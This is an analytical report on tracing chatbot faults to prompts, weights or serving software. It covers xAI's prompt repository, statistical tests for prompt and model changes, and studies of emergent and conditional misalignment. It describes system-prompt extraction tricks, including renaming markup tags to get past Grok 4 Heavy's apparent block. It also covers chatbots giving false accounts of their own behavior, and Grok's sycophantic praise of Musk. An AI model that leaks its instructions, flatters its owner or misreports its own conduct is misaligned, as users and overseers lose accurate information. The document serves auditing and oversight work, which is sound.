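The American Bazaar reports a "rare temporary generation glitch" as the company's explanation, but *Grok Is Having a Hard Time* (McKay, 2026) traces those words to the Grok account on X, which was replying to a user's complaint. McKay compares asking a chatbot about its own malfunction to "asking a dog to do math." Grok had already given contradictory explanations of its behavior in May 2025. Claude's explanations of its own behavior are also unreliable. In April, when the analyst Patrick Moorhead asked it about the Claude Code complaints, it replied that Anthropic had reduced default thinking "across all surfaces including claude.ai", but Anthropic's post-mortem lists only Claude Code and two related products.

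A serving fault is the most likely cause of Grok Lite's nonsense. The nonsense began suddenly, ended within days and affected one version of the product, and a fault in picking tokens would produce this kind of text. Each new word depends on those before it, so a few wrong picks can turn a sensible answer into a meaningless one. Starting a new chat would remove the wrong words, and doing so helped many users. But gibberish can also come from training, and Grok Lite may run on different weights from the bot on X, in which case the bot's good behavior would be little evidence against a training problem. xAI has not said which model Grok Lite used or what it repaired. Its status page reported no incident, whereas Anthropic had logged its own in September 2025 under the title *Model output quality*. TechCrunch could not reproduce the nonsense while users were still complaining.

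## How far can a published system prompt be trusted as evidence?

Outsiders who tried to trace these faults worked mostly from prompt text, because it is one of the few parts of a chatbot's configuration that they can sometimes read. Companies published some of this text, and users got some by having a chatbot print its instructions, but text from either source can be misleading.

### Who publishes prompts, and for which products

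| Company | Published text | Products covered | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Core prompt for each Claude model, with dated revisions | Claude apps, in some chats with web search off | Entries on its documentation site |
| xAI | Prompts for the Grok assistant and the @grok bot | Grok's apps and X | Staff copy them to GitHub by hand |
| OpenAI | Instructions for Codex | Codex only | Part of the program's public code |
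| Mistral | Instructions for its coding tool, Vibe | Vibe only | Part of the program's public code |

*Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), a comparison of eight companies by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, found no published system prompts for the main models of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba. In 2026 Willison called Anthropic the only major lab to publish the prompts for its user-facing chat systems, though xAI has also published prompts.

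Anthropic's archive of published system prompts goes back to the Claude 3 models of 2024. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*, describes software he built that checks the archive daily and turns it into a history of changes. Anthropic added a long ban on reproducing lyrics between Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, within days of the news that two music publishers were suing the company.

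The archive doesn't cover Claude Code, and it leaves out parts of the app prompt too. Willison noticed that Fable 5.1 could describe rules for a tool that ends abusive conversations, though the published prompt no longer mentioned the tool. Claude said that the software adds a block of instructions for each enabled feature after the core prompt. A chatbot's account of its own input is weak evidence, but this one has other support. Willison (2025), in *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt*, had already used leaked copies to find the tool instructions that Anthropic left out. The missing text can also be long. *AISPA* (2026), an audit of system prompts, compared two copies of the Claude Opus 4.6 prompt, one with about 102,000 characters and one with 237,000 that included full descriptions of the tools.

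Coding tools are easier to check. OpenAI publishes Codex's instructions along with the program's code, which is how outsiders found the line about goblins. But those files show only what the program sends, and the company's servers can add more. In August 2025 Willison asked GPT-5 for the current date through OpenAI's API, with no system prompt of his own, and got the right answer. When he added an instruction to speak French, the model still gave the date, in French. OpenAI was evidently inserting text that developers could not see or replace.

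### xAI's repository in July 2025

xAI opened its GitHub repository after the May incident and promised that the public could review every change to Grok's prompt. The events of July tested this promise.

| Change to Grok, July 2025 | Visible in the repository? |
|---|---|
| Rewritten prompt, including the "politically incorrect" line (July 6) | Yes |
| Software update that added deprecated instructions (July 7) | No |
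| The three lines xAI later blamed | No, neither then nor earlier |
| Deletion of the "politically incorrect" line (night of July 8) | Yes |
| Instructions to stop Grok 4 from searching for Musk's views and its own surname (by July 15) | Yes |

The repository therefore recorded some changes accurately but omitted the one that mattered most. Willison pointed out the omission on the day xAI published its explanation, and concluded that the company's manual process was "clearly not adequate for the job". In the Hacker News discussion *Grok 4 Heavy Protects it's System prompt*, Jeremy Howard, the data scientist who had counted Grok's citations of Musk, wrote that the repository wasn't synchronized with the live service. He compared it to X's publication of its recommendation algorithm, which he described as a subset of the code, frozen in time.

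xAI called the three lines deprecated, and if it retired them before opening the repository in May, they would not appear in its history. That would explain part of the gap, but the repository was still unreliable evidence, because for 16 hours the bot ran on instructions that were not in it. Observers who read the repository suspected a line they could see, and they might have been less sure without it.

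Willison recommended that xAI update the repository automatically whenever it deploys a new prompt. This would prevent staff from forgetting, but it might not have caught the July fault, since the lines came in through a change to the code upstream of the bot, not an edit to its prompt. To catch a fault like that, a company has to record the complete text its software passes to the model. That text includes users' messages, so the company could publish only its own portion.

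xAI's GitHub page shows that the prompts were last updated on November 18, 2025, while the code of its programming tool, Grok Build, was changed in September 2026. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute reported that xAI regularly released the full text of Grok's prompts, but the July episode had already shown this to be an overstatement. xAI has probably stopped publishing its edits, since it is hard to believe that a company that edited the prompts several times in one week then left them unchanged for almost ten months. The prompt repository therefore doesn't help explain the incidents of August 2026, when Grok repeated slogans from users' profiles and Grok Lite produced nonsense.

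### How accurate are extracted prompts?

When a company doesn't publish its system prompt, users can try to get the chatbot to reveal it. In the Hacker News discussion, Willison gave three reasons for trusting the extracted text. Different people using different tricks get the same text, language models are very good at repeating what they have just read, and he had never seen an invented prompt fool people. The last reason is weaker than it sounds, because an invented prompt that fooled everyone would never be discovered. Another commenter suggested that a company could hide a decoy prompt for the model to reveal. Willison thought somebody would eventually uncover the real one anyway.

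The best test of an extracted prompt is to compare it with the real one. In *Just Ask*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) had an automated agent question 41 commercial models. The prompt it extracted from Grok 4.1 Fast had a semantic similarity of 0.89 to the one xAI published, where 1 would be a perfect match in meaning. In a controlled test on four leading models with prompts the researchers had written, the average similarity was 0.72.

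Scores that compare the overall meaning of two texts are weak evidence of whether a particular line is present. An extraction that missed one sentence in a long prompt would score almost as high as a complete copy. The February 2025 instruction about Musk and Trump was a single line, and so was the length limit that made Claude Code worse. Of the 41 models, only Grok gave its prompt verbatim. The agent recovered detailed rules from 29% of the models, and only a basic identity and generic principles, such as being helpful and avoiding harm, from the other 68%.

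For most models, Zheng and colleagues had no real prompt to compare against, so they counted an extraction as successful if separate attempts produced similar text, with a score of at least 0.7. All 41 models met this standard. In the controlled tests, this consistency closely tracked accuracy, but those tests all had a real prompt to find. The agent reached the 41 models through an API service, and an open model offered that way may have no system prompt unless a developer supplies one. A model asked for a prompt it doesn't have could describe its training in much the same words every time. Eleven of the 41 also named the wrong company as their developer. An operator is unlikely to have written that in a prompt, so at least that part of the text probably came from the weights.

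Two accurate copies of the same prompt can also look very different. *AISPA* measured the overlap between copies as twice the number of matching characters divided by the combined length of both. Two copies of GPT-5's prompt overlapped by only 26.1%, because people had extracted them on different dates with different tools switched on. By the same formula, the two copies of the Opus 4.6 prompt would overlap by only 2 × 102 / (102 + 237), or about 60%, even if the longer one contained the shorter one word for word. Anyone treating a difference between two leaked prompts as proof of an edit first needs to know the date of each copy and which features were on.

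Grok 4 Heavy, a version of Grok 4 that cost $300 a month, shows another way an extraction can go wrong. In July 2025 a user asked for its system prompt, and after 98 seconds Heavy replied that it couldn't show it. Howard thought a monitoring program was deliberately cutting off replies that contained the prompt. Another user then asked Grok to replace the markup tags with underscores and got what looked like a prompt, which suggested that the app was merely failing to display the tags. Willison also suggested that Heavy might have found ordinary Grok 4's published prompt on the web and repeated it.

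If a published system prompt matches one extracted from the chatbot, that is normally evidence that both are accurate, but it means little if the chatbot could have read the published version. Testers should turn search off before extracting a prompt, and be wary of text that matches an old leak, since the model may have learned it in training.

Text taken directly from software is more reliable than anything a chatbot reports about its prompt. Willison has intercepted the prompt that Claude Code sends, and others have recovered its instructions by taking the program apart. These methods work for programs that run on the user's machine but not for a web chatbot whose prompt stays on the company's servers.

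### Testing which prompt is in use

A statistical test can detect a change in a system prompt without anyone seeing the prompt. Levin, Cherepanova and colleagues designed one in *Has My System Prompt Been Used?* (2025) for companies that suspect a rival of copying their prompts. Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, adapted it to detect when a company alters its chatbot's instructions to promote an ideology.

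The tester asks the chatbot a few questions several times each, and repeats this at a later date. A separate model turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The program averages the embeddings for each date and calculates how similar the two averages are. They would differ a little by chance, so the program also pools the answers to each question, splits them at random into two new groups and recalculates the similarity, many times. If nothing has changed, the real similarity should be typical of the random ones. The p-value is the share of random splits whose averages are at least as far apart as the real ones, and the tester reports a change if it is below 5%.

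The number of answers limits how small the p-value can be. With *n* questions asked *k* times on each date, there are C(2*k*, *k*)ⁿ ways to divide the answers, where C(2*k*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from 2*k*. Swapping the two dates gives the same similarity as the real division, so the p-value can't fall below 2 / C(2*k*, *k*)ⁿ. One question asked three times on each date gives 20 divisions and a minimum of 10%, which is too high to ever count as a change. Five questions asked twice on each date give 6⁵ = 7,776 divisions and a minimum of about 0.03%. Twenty answers could therefore be enough to show a drastic change, but a subtle one would take more.

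Kröger and Barkett tested for altered system prompts by putting sets of five questions to GPT-4o, its smaller version, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. Across all experiments, the test missed 10 of 454 altered prompts and raised a false alarm in 5 of 196 comparisons where the prompt was unchanged. Most of these prompts were only a few sentences long. For Grok 4, they took the long prompt from xAI's repository and made one version with a conservative Christian slant. The test detected the change in all 37 comparisons, but a whole worldview is much easier to detect than one added line. They could not test xAI's actual edit of May 2025 because the company never released it.

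The test shows that replies have changed but not why. Kröger and Barkett assume that the model stays the same, which an outsider can't be sure of. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026), a paper on a related method, lists fine-tuning, further reinforcement learning and quantization (storing the weights at lower precision) alongside prompt edits as possible changes to a deployed model. The test would probably have raised an alarm about ChatGPT on April 25, 2025, because of new weights. It can also react to trivial edits, since Levin and colleagues found that even typing errors in a prompt can shift the answers measurably. A tester who ran it daily at the 5% threshold would get about 18 false alarms a year if nothing changed.

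To check whether a chatbot app uses its published prompt, a tester needs to compare the app's answers with answers from the same weights given that prompt. The API is the obvious source for the second set, but it may run a different version of the model, and it lacks the app's memory and search results. It may also insert its own text, as OpenAI's API did with GPT-5, and xAI's repository includes prompts that xAI places before API users' requests. Any of these differences could cause a mismatch, and a match shows only that the test found no difference.

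A cooperating company could add a mark to its prompt so that the public can check that the published version is live. *PromptCOS* (2025) proposes such marks for owners who want to prove that someone has stolen their prompt. The owner adds a few tokens that make the chatbot give a recognizable answer to a particular question. The mark would not reveal whether anything else was in the input, so @grok could have passed this check on July 8 with the three deprecated lines in place.

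### What a prompt history can prove

With a complete and accurate history of a chatbot's prompt, outsiders would know its wording on every date. That is enough to rule out some explanations, as the March 2025 copy of ChatGPT's prompt did for the "vibe" line. The history would also show edits that coincided with a fault, like the length limit in Claude Code's prompt.

But a prompt history would not show the lowered reasoning effort or the caching bug, which also made Claude Code worse, and it would not show retrieved content. When Grok 4 began to search for Musk's posts, only the fix appeared in the repository. New weights don't appear in a prompt history either, so outsiders who rely on one will tend to blame prompts.

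A new line in a system prompt isn't always a response to misbehavior. In his post on Claude 4's prompt, Willison compared system prompts to warning signs, which hint that somebody once did something stupid. The goblin instruction fits this well, but Anthropic's ban on lyrics looks like a response to a lawsuit. The prompt for Claude Opus 5 includes the fact that US export controls led Anthropic to suspend two models in June 2026. Anthropic added this because the model's training data ended before the suspension. Neither line is evidence that Claude had been misbehaving.

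### Rules on disclosure, and the case against it

The European Union's voluntary code of practice for advanced AI models requires signatories to include the system prompt in a Model Report, which goes to the EU's AI Office, not to the public. After an incident, a regulator could compare the prompt in the report with the one in use. But the code, as the Future of Life Institute reproduces it, refers to "the system prompt" in the singular, although a model can have more than one.

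On July 23, 2025, two weeks after Grok's posts about Hitler, President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, directing US agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. Vendors may demonstrate neutrality by disclosing the system prompt, but they may disclose specifications, evaluations or other documentation instead. Under December 2025 guidance from the Office of Management and Budget, agencies ask vendors for documents such as acceptable-use policies and model cards. Any disclosure goes to the agency buying the model, so people who use the same company's public chatbot may learn nothing from it.

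Companies have reasons to keep prompts private. A prompt can reveal when a model makes exceptions to its rules. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a model that answers dangerous questions in more detail when the setting appears educational. An attacker who read that prompt would know what to pretend. Companies also spend money on writing prompts, and *PromptCOS* treats them as valuable property that competitors may steal.

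The security argument for keeping prompts secret is weaker because secrecy doesn't work well. When Zheng and colleagues instructed four leading models not to reveal their prompts, the similarity of the extracted text to the real one fell only from 0.72 to 0.68. Describing the attackers' methods to the models lowered it to 0.59. A determined attacker can still learn a good deal, while a reporter or researcher who needs the exact wording of one line may not get it. Copying is a more reasonable worry for a small company whose product is mostly a prompt than for one that trains its own model.

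Publishing only some instructions can mislead observers, as when xAI's repository led them to suspect the wrong line. A company unwilling to publish all its instructions could still publish the date and time of every change to them, including changes made by software, and name the products affected. Attackers would learn almost nothing from such a log, but outsiders could at least tell whether a fault began with an edit they had not seen.

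## What can an outsider test without access to the weights?

No company publishes a dated log of every change to its chatbot, which would show outsiders when it was altered. But outsiders can read the chatbot's replies, ask it more questions and, for many models, write their own system prompt through an API. This lets them run several of the comparisons a company would run, and the first ones cost almost nothing.

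### Save the replies, then compare surfaces

The easiest step is to save a full record immediately. Many of Grok's worst posts in May and July 2025 soon disappeared from X, and a screenshot rarely shows the thread that led to a reply. A useful record includes the whole conversation, the exact time, the product, the model name in the menu, the settings for search, memory and reasoning effort, and any links or visible reasoning. For API tests, it should also include the system fingerprint. Testers should save ordinary replies too, since they can't estimate how often the fault occurs from bad replies alone.

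Next, the tester sends the same question several times to every surface, such as the app, the bot and the API, in new chats with memory turned off. Sending all the copies at about the same time reduces the chance that an update arrives between batches. For *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) built a tool that held each question until a fresh window was ready on every service, then submitted all the copies within seconds. A fault that appears on only one surface most likely comes from that surface's configuration. If it appears everywhere, including in an API request with no system prompt, the weights are the most likely cause.

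These two steps provide most of the clues that people use to guess at a cause. All of the clues can mislead:

| Clue | What it usually suggests | A case that misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Onset | A fault that starts within hours comes from an edit to the configuration | ChatGPT's flattery started within a day or so, and arrived with new weights |
| Spread across surfaces | A fault on one surface comes from that surface's configuration | Early snapshots of Claude Opus 4 helped with clearly harmful requests only under custom system prompts, partly because of a gap in their training data |
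| Dependence on topic | A fault that appears whatever the question comes from text placed before every question | ChatGPT's goblins appeared in answers about ovens, and came mostly from training |
| Speed of reversal | A fault that ends within a day came from an edit that the company reversed | OpenAI put ChatGPT back on older weights in about 24 hours |

A gradual decline can also mislead, since three configuration changes made Claude Code seem to get worse over weeks. Even a repair that requires retraining can be small. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on a little harmless data, some of it unrelated to safety, can reverse broad misbehavior caused by earlier fine-tuning.

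### Experiments through the API

If the model is available through an API, the tester can run it with no system prompt and then with the prompt that the company published or users extracted. A fault that appears both times points to the weights, unless the provider inserts hidden text, as OpenAI did with GPT-5. If the fault appears only with the prompt, the prompt is needed to produce it in that model. If the company still offers an older dated version, the tester can repeat both tests on it to complete the two-by-two comparison of model version and prompt.

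A tester who can produce the fault with a known prompt can look for the line responsible. For a 40-line prompt, removing lines one at a time and collecting 300 replies for each version would take 12,000 replies. Testing each half of the prompt separately, keeping the half that still produces the fault and dividing it again would take about six rounds and 3,600 replies. If neither half produces the fault, it probably requires lines from both halves together, and the tester has to go back to removing lines one at a time.

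Many faults also depend on what the chatbot has read, so the tester should replay the original thread and any retrieved pages, then repeat the test with harmless text of about the same length in their place. The replay has to keep the original format. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave a Gemini model eight pieces of reckless financial advice and then asked it questions on other subjects. When the advice appeared as documents to consult, none of the answers were harmful or hostile. When the researchers added an instruction to continue the documents' style and attitude, 68% were. xAI blamed Grok's praise of Hitler on a similar instruction to reflect the tone of users' posts. A tester who pasted the original thread into a chat as a quotation could easily have seen nothing wrong.

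Finally, a tester who saved enough earlier replies for comparison can repeat the same questions after the company announces a fix. The most informative result is a difference between the app and the API. If the fault disappears from the app but remains in the API with no system prompt, the company has probably suppressed a trained habit with an instruction or a filter. If it disappears from both on the same day, the company has probably changed the weights or software that the two share.

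### Why an API result may not hold for the app

Wang and colleagues compared ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini with the matching API models between March and May 2026, using seven systems and nine benchmarks. Accuracy was on average 3.4 percentage points higher through the API, and repeated answers agreed more often. The gap was much larger on some tests of behavior. One sycophancy test gives the model an account of a personal conflict, then a version with the moral roles reversed, and checks whether it sides with the writer both times. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 28.4 points better on this test through the API than in the app.

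For five of the systems, Wang and colleagues tested whether system prompts circulated by users would make the API behave like the app. The API's replies became about as inconsistent as the app's, but the average absolute difference in accuracy between the two only fell from 6.5 points to 6.4. Changing the sampling and reasoning settings didn't close the gap either. Some of the gap may come from different weights, since outsiders can't confirm that an app and an API run the same checkpoint.

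Testing through the API can overstate or understate how badly a chatbot behaves in its app, and it is hard to predict which. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, ran 56 conversations of 20 turns in which another model played a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behavior, such as flattery and reinforcing delusions, through the API as in ChatGPT, while GPT-5 did somewhat worse in ChatGPT. OpenAI's documentation presents both API models as ways to evaluate how ChatGPT behaves.

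An API model can also change while keeping the same name. In October 2025, Kirgis and colleagues tested models with the same 14 opening messages that another benchmark had used in August. In August, GPT-5's API model showed roughly ten times as much harmful behavior as helpful behavior, such as disagreeing with the user or suggesting outside help. By October the ratio had reversed. Different testing methods could explain this, but GPT-4o's results stayed about the same, so a change in OpenAI's service is more likely.

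Reproducing a fault on a bare API is strong evidence that the weights are responsible, because so little else is present. Failing to reproduce it doesn't rule out the weights and gives little evidence about the app.

### How many replies are enough?

If a fault occurs in 1% of an API's replies, a tester who sends 300 questions has a 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%, chance of never seeing it. A test with 300 clean replies therefore rules out fault rates above about 1%, with the usual 5% risk of error. After *n* clean replies, the highest rate still plausible is roughly 3/*n*. When Migliarini and colleagues collected Grok's public replies, their program flagged 0.09% as toxic. A test of 300 replies would miss a fault that rare about three times in four, yet on a service with millions of users it could still make the news every day.

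Comparing two prompts is harder. Suppose the fault appears in 12 of 100 replies with a suspect line and 4 of 100 without it, or 8% overall. If the line had no effect, the difference between the two rates would typically vary by √(0.08 × 0.92 × (1/100 + 1/100)), or about 3.8 percentage points. The observed difference of 8 points is about 2.1 times that (z = 8/3.8). Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in about 4% of such comparisons. Fisher's exact test, which is more reliable for small counts, gives 6.5%.

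If the tester suspected this line from the start, the result would be moderate evidence. It would be much weaker if the tester had tried 20 lines and reported the one with the largest gap. Even if all 20 lines were harmless, the chance that at least one would produce z of 2.1 or more is about 1 − 0.963²⁰, or 53%. One correction is to divide the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons, which gives 0.25% here and requires z of about 3. To detect a true difference between 12% and 4% at that threshold four times out of five, the tester would need about 340 replies with each prompt. Retesting only the most suspicious line with new replies usually takes fewer. Wang and colleagues made 63 comparisons between apps and APIs, enough to expect about three false alarms at the 5% level, and corrected for this.

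### Detecting a changed or substituted model

An outsider can also use statistical tests to check whether an API is still serving the same model, without looking for a particular fault. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares replies from an API with replies from a reference copy of the model. The tests used 25 prompts, each a fragment of Wikipedia to continue, with an average of ten replies per prompt and at most 50 tokens per reply.

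The method scores two replies to the same prompt by the number of positions at which they have the same token. If the API serves the reference model, a reply from the API should resemble a reference reply as much as two reference replies resemble each other. The test statistic is:

distance = (average similarity within the reference) + (average similarity within the API) − 2 × (average similarity between the two)

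For example, if replies match at 12 positions on average within each group but at only 9 between the groups, the distance is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6. Identical models would give a distance near zero. To find how large a distance chance can produce, the tester draws two groups of replies from the reference model alone and repeats the calculation many times.

In simulations, Gao and colleagues altered models by storing their weights at lower precision or adding a hidden watermark to their output. Their test detected the change in a median of 77.4% of trials, though it often missed the mildest loss of precision. It also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after a single pass through 1,000 examples, even when the examples were computer code and the test used Wikipedia. Outsiders can therefore notice that a model was retrained without guessing what the company trained it to do. In summer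 2024, they tested 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models, for less than $1 each, and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had released.

Simpler methods often fail. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that trained text classifiers did no better than chance at distinguishing a model from a lower-precision copy of itself. Asking a model what it is reveals at most its family and developer, and a system prompt identifying the model as Meta's Llama made even those answers much less reliable. Cai and colleagues also got worse results from the equality test than Gao and colleagues did, detecting lower precision in smaller models less than 20% of the time. They point out that a dishonest provider could recognize well-known test questions and send only those to the real model.

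A provider might also replace the model for only some requests. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a test for this that allows for differences in how honest providers run the same model. Across 143,955 responses, its false alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 honest services. When a cheaper model answered 10% of requests, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), a study of companies that resell access to well-known models, notes that passing an equality test does not prove a provider is honest, because the test covers only the prompts the tester chose.

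Anyone can download a reference copy of Llama. For ChatGPT or Grok, the only available reference is the same API on an earlier date, so outsiders have to collect replies before anything goes wrong. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method cheap enough to run every hour. Some APIs can return the logarithms of the probabilities the model gives the most likely next tokens. The tester sends the letter "x", requests one token and records these values. They vary slightly between requests, so the test averages them over two periods and, like the test for changed prompts, checks the difference against random regroupings. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks cost $0.14 a year, compared with $146 for the equality test. In experiments, the method detected changes as small as one step of fine-tuning.

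Chauvin and colleagues checked 189 services from 10 providers every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. One was on Grok 4, between July and October 2025. They had asked xAI about an earlier suspected change and received no reply. Another 34 were on models whose weights are public, so most of the changes were probably in how providers ran the models. The method can't tell whether a change came from the weights, the software or a system prompt. It also needs next-token probabilities, and it worked on only 23% of the services that responded on OpenRouter, a site that gives access to many providers' models. Anthropic did not return these probabilities in March 2025, according to Cai and colleagues. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* describes a method that doesn't need them. It searches for prompts to which a model has more than one equally likely next token.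 Even a slight change to the model can alter how often each of those tokens appears, so the tester only has to read the output.

These tests are most useful for tracing a cause when the date of the fault is known. If an app misbehaves and hourly checks of the same model's API show a change that day, the cause is probably something the app and the API share, such as the weights or the serving software. If the checks show no change, the app's own configuration is the more likely cause, provided the app runs the same model.

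### The same behavior can come from training or from the prompt

A skeptic could argue that none of this identifies a cause, because a company can produce the same misbehavior by training a model or by writing a prompt. The best evidence comes from research on emergent misalignment, in which bad behavior spreads from one narrow field to others. This effect might have contributed to Grok's praise of Hitler. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 by fine-tuning models to write insecure code. Afonin and colleagues later found that examples in the prompt could produce it without changing the weights.

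Later experiments produced similar rates of misaligned replies through training and through prompting. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested three models, each trained on one kind of bad advice, and collected 1,344 replies from each to questions on other subjects. The rate of misaligned replies was 34.5% for the model trained on bad financial advice, 27.3% for sports and 26.8% for medicine. Liu and colleagues instead put eight examples in a prompt. When they presented the examples as the assistant's own earlier answers, the misalignment rate was 30.0 points higher for finance and 31.6 points higher for extreme sports than when they presented the same advice as documents, which gave a rate below 1%. The two studies used different questions and graders, so the match is partly luck, but a reader who saw only the replies couldn't tell which kind of model had written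 them.

Both routes may also depend on the same pattern of activity inside the model. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identifies such a pattern, which was present before fine-tuning. A model fine-tuned on insecure code gave misaligned answers 27.7% of the time, but gave none when the researchers blocked the pattern during training. Amplifying the pattern in a model without this fine-tuning led to misaligned answers 45.4% of the time.

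A fault that training creates but only a certain prompt reveals is even harder for outsiders to trace. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful conversation. The rate of misaligned answers stayed below 0.4% with no system prompt, but was 22.3% with a system prompt that only asked the model to format its answer as Python code. A tester who ran the API with and without that prompt would blame the prompt, which contains nothing harmful. The researchers could trace the fault to training because the rate rose with the share of insecure code in the training data, which outsiders can't see. An outsider's best test is to give the same prompt to other models. If they behave normally, the suspect model's weights must have contributed.

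The objection is right about replies but too strong about experiments, because faults caused by the prompt and faults caused by training respond differently when the tester changes the input. Examples in a prompt stop having an effect when the tester removes them, while a fault that training has made general persists. Outsiders can therefore show that a fault survives without the company's prompt, or that a given prompt is enough to produce it. They can rarely show that the weights are sound, because models respond too differently to the same prompt. Several other models that Liu and colleagues tested were unaffected by the same harmful examples.

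### Grok's praise of Elon Musk

In November 2025, Grok began to lavish praise on its owner, Elon Musk, on X. Engadget's *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise* reports that Grok called Musk smarter than Albert Einstein, fitter than the basketball player LeBron James and the "undisputed pinnacle of holistic fitness". Users invented increasingly absurd contests, and Grok kept naming Musk the winner, according to eWeek's *Elon Musk Tops Every Grok Matchup, No Matter the Prompt* (2025). xAI appeared to be deleting the posts. Musk wrote that Grok had been "manipulated by adversarial prompting into saying absurdly positive things about me."

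The public evidence fits at least three explanations. Complex's *Grok Glazingly Argues Elon Musk Is More Fit Than LeBron James* notes that the praise appeared days after xAI released Grok 4.1, which suggests the new weights caused it. But companies often write a new prompt for a new model, and xAI last updated its public prompt repository on November 18, during the same week. Musk's explanation has some support too, since users were clearly trying to provoke the bot. The examples Liu and colleagues placed in the prompt raised Grok 4.1's misalignment rate by 10.9 points for finance, though they affected Gemini more. A thread full of praise for Musk could plausibly lead Grok to add more.

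The clues in the earlier table don't show whether the praise came from the configuration or the weights. It began suddenly, but the model had just changed, and perhaps the prompt had too. The praise was all about Musk, which is consistent with a trained bias, a line in the prompt or users who kept asking about him. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of that week's replies from the bot on X with those from the Grok app or API, and the million posts that Migliarini and colleagues collected stop in October, before the praise began.

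A decisive test would not have needed hundreds of replies, because the fault was so frequent. The tester would ask Grok 4.1 through the API, with no system prompt, whether Musk or James is fitter, and then replace Musk with another wealthy executive of about the same age. If Musk wins and the other executive loses, the bias is probably in the weights. If both win, Grok may flatter whoever the question seems to favor. If neither wins, the tester would add the published prompt, then the version from before November 18, and then one of the original threads. If only the thread produced the praise, Musk's explanation would be largely right, though the tester would still have to repeat that test with the other executive's name.

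Until someone runs that test, a bias in the weights seems somewhat more likely than a stray line in the prompt. Four months earlier, Grok 4 had searched for Musk's opinions before giving its own, a habit that probably came from training. Baiting explains why the contests were so silly, but it explains less well why Musk won them. The test remained possible for some time, since Liu and colleagues could still use Grok 4.1 for their 2026 paper.

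## Who answers when the company blames the configuration?

In February 2025, an xAI cofounder blamed a problem with Grok on an "ex-OpenAI employee that hasn't fully absorbed xAI's culture yet," in a remark Czopek quotes. After Grok's posts about Hitler that July, Elon Musk complained that it was too easy to manipulate, and xAI then blamed retired instructions. When Grok lavished praise on Musk in November, he blamed the users who had baited it. Each explanation may be right about the cause, but none settles who should have prevented the fault or who owes something to the people it harmed.

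### One company or two

Responsibility for a chatbot's replies can fall on four parties, and one company can be several of them.

| Role | Bing Chat, 2023 | @grok on X, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Developer, which trains the model | OpenAI, working with Microsoft on fine-tuning | xAI |
| Deployer, which writes the prompt and runs the service | Microsoft | xAI |
| Platform, where the replies appear | Microsoft's search engine | X, which xAI owned |
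| Users and strangers, whose text the model reads | Bing users and the authors of web pages | X users |

In the Bing case, OpenAI knew the model best, but Microsoft chose the launch date, the prompt and the length of conversations. Roach, citing the Wall Street Journal, writes that some Microsoft employees were unhappy about their restricted access to OpenAI's models. Microsoft may therefore have been answering for weights that its own staff could not fully examine. That only partly excuses Microsoft, because it could still have tested the finished chatbot in long arguments, and OpenAI had reportedly warned it about bizarre replies.

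Microsoft also had little to gain from blaming OpenAI's model. It had invested $10 billion in OpenAI in early 2023 and sold OpenAI's technology to its own customers, sometimes in competition with OpenAI. By blaming long conversations, it avoided criticizing a product it was selling.

The split between Microsoft and OpenAI did help outsiders, though. The strongest published evidence against Microsoft's explanation is the report of OpenAI's warning, which became public because people at two companies with different interests knew about it. xAI trained Grok, wrote its instructions and owned the site where its replies appeared, so no second company had the information to contradict xAI.

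Users have some responsibility too. Someone who goads a bot into recommending a second Holocaust has done something wrong. But xAI decided that Grok would answer strangers in public, under its own name, after reading whatever they had written. The company could foresee that some would try to embarrass it.

### What changes if the cause is a prompt

If a faulty prompt caused the harm, the deployer could usually have prevented it by testing the new wording or requiring a second person to approve it. A developer that only sells access to the model doesn't see every customer's prompt in advance, but it can help by training the model to refuse the worst instructions.

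It also changes which customers need a warning. A business that uses the same weights with its own prompt doesn't inherit the bad wording, though it could still trigger the fault by writing something similar. To assess that risk, the business needs to know which text caused the fault and how often that text triggers it in the version it buys. After the July 2025 incident, xAI published the text but no rates.

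Blaming an employee is a poor excuse for a company. In most legal systems, an employer is liable to outsiders for what its staff do in the course of their work, even when they break company rules, with exceptions for staff who act purely for their own ends. Editing a chatbot's prompt is part of somebody's job at xAI, so an edit that skipped review looks more like work done badly than a private act.

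*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) draws on aviation, where a standard method looks past the employee and sorts the causes of an accident into unsafe acts, the conditions that preceded them, failures of supervision and the influence of the organization. Under this method, the unsafe act behind Grok's repeated replies about South Africa in May 2025 was the 3:15 AM edit to its prompt. The condition was that one person could change a live prompt alone. Supervision failed when nobody stopped the replies for hours. The organization had not fixed this weakness after a similar lapse in February.

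xAI's own remedies, such as extra checks before edits, dealt with these wider causes. That would have been a strange response if it had thought the problem was one person's character.

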